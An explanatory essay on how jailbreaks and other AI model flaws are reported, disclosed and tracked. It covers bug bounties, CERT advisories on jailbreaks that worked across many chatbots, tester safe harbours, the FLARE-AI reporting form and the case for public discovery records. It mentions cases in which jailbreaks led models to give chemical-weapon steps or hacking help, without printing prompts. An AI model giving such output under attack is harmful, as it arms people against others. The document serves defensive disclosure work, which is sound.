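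Assessors inside a company would need the right to publish their findings, because the company could otherwise invite several assessors and release only the favourable reports. Redactions are sometimes necessary, for instance to keep a working jailbreak secret until the company has fixed the flaw, but they could also hide how long the company had known about it. A limited scope can conceal even more, because readers won't see redactions for anything assessors weren't allowed to examine. Each report could therefore state its agreed scope, the number of redactions and the reason for each, and any delay the company requested.

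Embedded assessors could also check how a company runs its bounty program. Ozment wanted a third party to judge reports because a company saves money by calling a valid report minor or a duplicate. An assessor with access to the records could recheck a random sample of 100 rejected reports each year and publish how many were wrongly rejected, without revealing the attacks.

The examiners who work inside large banks are a possible model for AI assessors. They are employed by a regulator with legal powers, so a bank can't send them away because it dislikes their findings. An AI company that had invited assessors voluntarily could end the arrangement. A fund paid for by a levy could hire assessors for fixed terms so that they wouldn't lose their income after a critical report, but it would take a law to guarantee that they could still enter the building.

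## What should happen to a flaw once it is reported?

Software companies and security researchers usually handle a report through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). *The CERT Guide to CVD*, from the CERT Coordination Center, describes this as collecting information from the people who find vulnerabilities, sharing it with those who need it, and telling the public about the vulnerabilities and how to reduce the risk.

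Suppose the faulty search box belongs to a program that 40 online shops use. On 1 March the researcher privately tells the program's maker, and they agree to publish the details on 1 June. Staff triage the report within a week and release a fix in mid-April, which gives the shops about six weeks to install it. If the maker does nothing, the researcher still publishes on 1 June, and the shops can at least switch off the search box. The private period keeps the details from attackers while staff work on a fix, and the deadline gives the maker a reason not to delay.

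Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that flaws are traditionally kept private for a few months. Researchers could still warn other affected companies during that time. If there are many such companies, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all, help arrange repairs and publish an advisory. It has done this for software since 1988.

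The process works best when a repair is ready by the deadline and publishing the flaw is safe once users have installed it. Many AI flaws have no complete repair, so a published jailbreak may still work years later with a little rewording. Unlike the maker of the search program, an AI company can update a model that runs on its own computers for every user at once. It can't do this for downloaded copies of open-weight models, so a published jailbreak can keep working on those indefinitely.

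### One flaw, many companies

In 2025 two people reported jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on most of the leading chatbots. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the advisory on 25 April, giving the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17.

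According to the advisory, various companies provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But its entries for individual companies include a statement only from DeepSeek, which regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in its system's architecture. DeepSeek's entry marks it as unaffected by one of the jailbreaks, although the advisory elsewhere lists its chatbot as affected. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is also listed as affected. The advisory gives no repair dates for any company, so a reader can't tell which chatbots still had the flaws when it was published.

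*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can work out the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation. The researchers began notifying 28 AI providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never responded despite reminders.

The researchers chose to publish in November because publishing after the first repairs in August would have left Microsoft's customers exposed for about two more months, and if they had waited for every provider, they would probably never have published. This flaw was easier to repair than most jailbreaks, because providers could hide the telltale patterns in their network traffic with ordinary code.

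### Which reports AI companies accept

Testers first need somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no public channel for reporting weaknesses at 36% of them, not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. Among companies that make AI models, only 8% had no channel.

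Just 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many of these policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Theft of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
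| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept a flaw report when the flaw breaks a traditional security rule, for instance by exposing another customer's data. Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies excluded flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a real security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for an AI model, and five said the problem was hard to reproduce. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Most of the objections were about what counts as a security problem, so better repair methods would not remove them.

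One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That makes sense if a user tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem, but much less if the chatbot explains how to build a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

The study covers written policies up to August 2025, and companies don't always follow them literally. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI flaws, but it still patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies whose policies, like Cursor's, don't mention AI flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in one of their products can report it but can't tell whether the company will act.

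The policies also give little detail about timing. Among those that mentioned AI, 65% included some commitment about how the company would respond, such as a timetable, compared with 31% of the others. These commitments ranged from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible", and the latter gives a researcher no basis for setting a publication date.

Many companies build products on models they can't repair themselves. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either pass relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which AI services they use. Otherwise the report may stay with a company that can only add a filter to its own product, while every other product built on the same model remains exposed.

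### Legal protection for testers

A 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system for disclosing AI flaws, modelled on the one for software. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researchers recommended a standard report form, protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

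Good-faith testers would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. In return, companies would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) or ban their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

Testers need this protection because they have to make forbidden requests to find out whether a model refuses them, and doing so usually breaks the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A ban would also stop a tester from checking whether the company's fix worked.

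In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt to authorise testing and protect the testers. HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research excludes bad-faith work, such as finding a vulnerability to extort money.

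In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from the same programmes. Safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so someone testing whether a jailbreak works on five companies' models needs it from all five.

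### One form for many recipients

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system based on some of the 2025 proposals. They first compared 12 existing systems from AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name, but not for its version or whether the reporter had used it through a website or another company's product. Developers need those details to reproduce a flaw.

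FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone use it with bad intent?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence. The other answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to about 30. The system then produces a file in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests developers, databases and coordinators to send it to, from which the reporter chooses. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so attackers can't steal a central collection of unrepaired flaws.

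Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed prototypes of their reporting form to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. Their complaints led the team to add definitions of technical terms, descriptions for uploaded files, and an "unknown" option for people who couldn't identify the model. The sessions made the form easier to complete, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

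Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI as a demo on 1 July 2026, when it delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to the CERT Coordination Center's system, where experts review each report and contact the affected companies if necessary. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, as they would for a software vulnerability. But according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, required all reports meant for it to go through its own new platform after 17 November 2026, so a reporter who wants CISA to act can no longer rely on a report to CERT alone.

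Sending one report to many companies saves the reporter time but may increase the total cost of triage. If a worthless report goes to 12 organisations and each spends $200 checking it, they waste $2,400 in total. Some of the security researchers who advised the team expected many near-identical reports and suggested software that would recognise them by meaning. Alternatively, a coordinator could check each report once and forward only the valid ones, though this would delay urgent warnings.

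### The dispute over publication

Publishing a flaw lets other companies check their own models and lets customers restrict what an agent may do until a fix is ready. It also lets researchers study whether flaws are becoming harder to find. Keeping the flaw secret limits how many people can misuse it, which matters most when it cannot be fully fixed.

Anthropic takes this into account in its draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. A technique gets the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. Anthropic can raise the rating further if there is no prospect of a fix soon.

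#### Non-disclosure agreements

The private bounties for biological jailbreaks have the strictest confidentiality terms, which might prevent winners from saying they won a prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to keep all their prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications confidential. Anthropic's agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent.

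It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak through OpenAI's bounty programme and suspects that it works on Gemini. Telling Google could break the agreement with OpenAI, but Google's users could be left exposed if the tester stays silent. A tester who refuses to sign the agreement can't join the programme and may have no suitable way to report the jailbreak.

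Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral observers. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for AI companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general, but Barton-Cooper used the address that xAI's bounty rules give for reports about its models.

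Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, although Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. People who report a jailbreak can tell other affected companies, and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government, which had intervened over Fable 5's hacking abilities. The kind of harm may also justify some of the difference. If a jailbreak exposes a software vulnerability, programmers can repair the software, but nobody can make an exposed method for making a biological weapon harmless again. This is a strong argument for hiding the prompts and the model's answers, but a weak one for hiding how many jailbreaks testers found or how long the repairs took.

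#### A middle course

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let testers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Testers could always notify governments and other affected companies. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, similarly describes the general strategies that worked but leaves out the exact prompts, which other researchers can request.

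None of the three companies was told about the jailbreaks before *ADVERSA* came out, on the grounds that the strategies were already well known. This reasoning is less convincing. If a well-known strategy still works on a current model, the company needs to know, because it either never repaired the flaw or made a repair that failed.

How much the tester publishes should depend on how fully the flaw has been repaired by the deadline. If every affected company has deployed a complete repair, the tester can publish the full details, as with a software flaw. If repairs stop only some versions of an attack, the tester should publish the type of flaw and share the prompts only with vetted researchers. The most dangerous biological prompts may have to stay secret indefinitely. Even then, the affected companies should learn of the flaw at once, and the public should eventually learn that it existed.

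### A minimum public record

Researchers can draw a discovery curve without seeing a single attack prompt. A testing programme would need to publish the following:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the report arrived | Shows how the number of finds changes over time |
| System version | Model, filters, settings and tools | Shows whether a jump in finds followed an update |
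| Effort | Testers, hours and attempts each month, including months with no finds | Gives finds per hour as well as per month |
| Type of flaw | Technique, from a list fixed in advance, and harmful result | Stops rewordings from counting as new flaws |
| Duplicates | Number of people who reported it independently | Helps estimate how many flaws remain |
| Repair date | When the repair reached users, or "none" | Shows how long the flaw was open to attack and to duplicate reports |
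| Retest result | Whether the original attack and new versions of it still work, and on which system | Shows whether the repair worked and lasted |

Testers' effort is the hardest item to collect. A company could ask testers to estimate their hours in each report, and it could count the attempts made from accounts they register with it. Rough figures would still be useful as long as the company collected them the same way every month. It should include the effort of testers who found nothing, or the record will make flaws look easier to find than they are.

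Duplicates and repair dates are most useful together. Suppose a programme receives 40 valid reports in three months, covering 22 flaws, 14 of which were reported only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is 14 in 40, or 35%. But if the company repaired six of those 14 within a day and left the other 16 flaws open for the whole period, other testers had almost no time to find the six, so those flaws look rarer than they are. Excluding them lowers the estimate to 8 in 34, or 24%. Without the repair dates, a reader would overestimate how much was left to find.

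A public entry for an unrepaired flaw could show attackers where to look, even if it leaves out the prompt. A programme could publish only the total number of unrepaired flaws, and release each full entry after the repair or after six months, whichever comes first. For the most dangerous flaws, it could leave the type vague. A discovery curve that is six months out of date can still show whether flaws are becoming scarcer.

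Companies may resist keeping such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that documenting a model's risks could help people who later sue the developer. A company that reports every flaw will also look worse than a competitor that reports none, which is a good reason for an independent body to publish the same items for all companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks in each model and the time taken to fix them. It should also publish testing effort and duplicate reports, which are needed to plot discovery curves.

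### What existing databases contain

Several sources already hold part of this record. CERT's advisory on the 2025 jailbreaks gives the dates CERT notified each company, the affected services and a general description of each flaw. The AI Incident Database gathers incidents from news reports, so it is better for studying harm that has already happened than flaws that testers find before they cause harm. The AI Vulnerability Database collects reports of flaws from the public. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has the longest form of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared.

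Retest results are rarer. 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI backed by Mozilla, tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each model and counts the ones that still work. It counted 11 that worked on Fable 5 before the model's withdrawal in June 2026. If 0DIN published the same count for every version, along with the date of each jailbreak and the size of the catalogue, outsiders could see how quickly companies were blocking old attacks. The size matters because 11 successes out of 20 jailbreaks would be much more worrying than 11 out of 2,000.

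Contest logs are the best source of data on effort, but they don't cover repairs. Bounty platforms have records of duplicate reports and dates, though they rarely publish them for individual flaws.

Longpre and colleagues compared the 12 forms on about 30 kinds of information, including the severity of a flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The list did not include effort, duplicates or retest results. Reporters could estimate their own effort, but the company or coordinator has to add the other two later, because they become known only after the reporter sends the form.

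To do that, staff need a way to link later events to the original report. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI recommend giving each report a unique ID, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. FLARE-AI already does this, and its design lets recipients send back status updates on a flaw. Its developers could add fields for the repair date, duplicates and retest results without lengthening the form for the person reporting the flaw.
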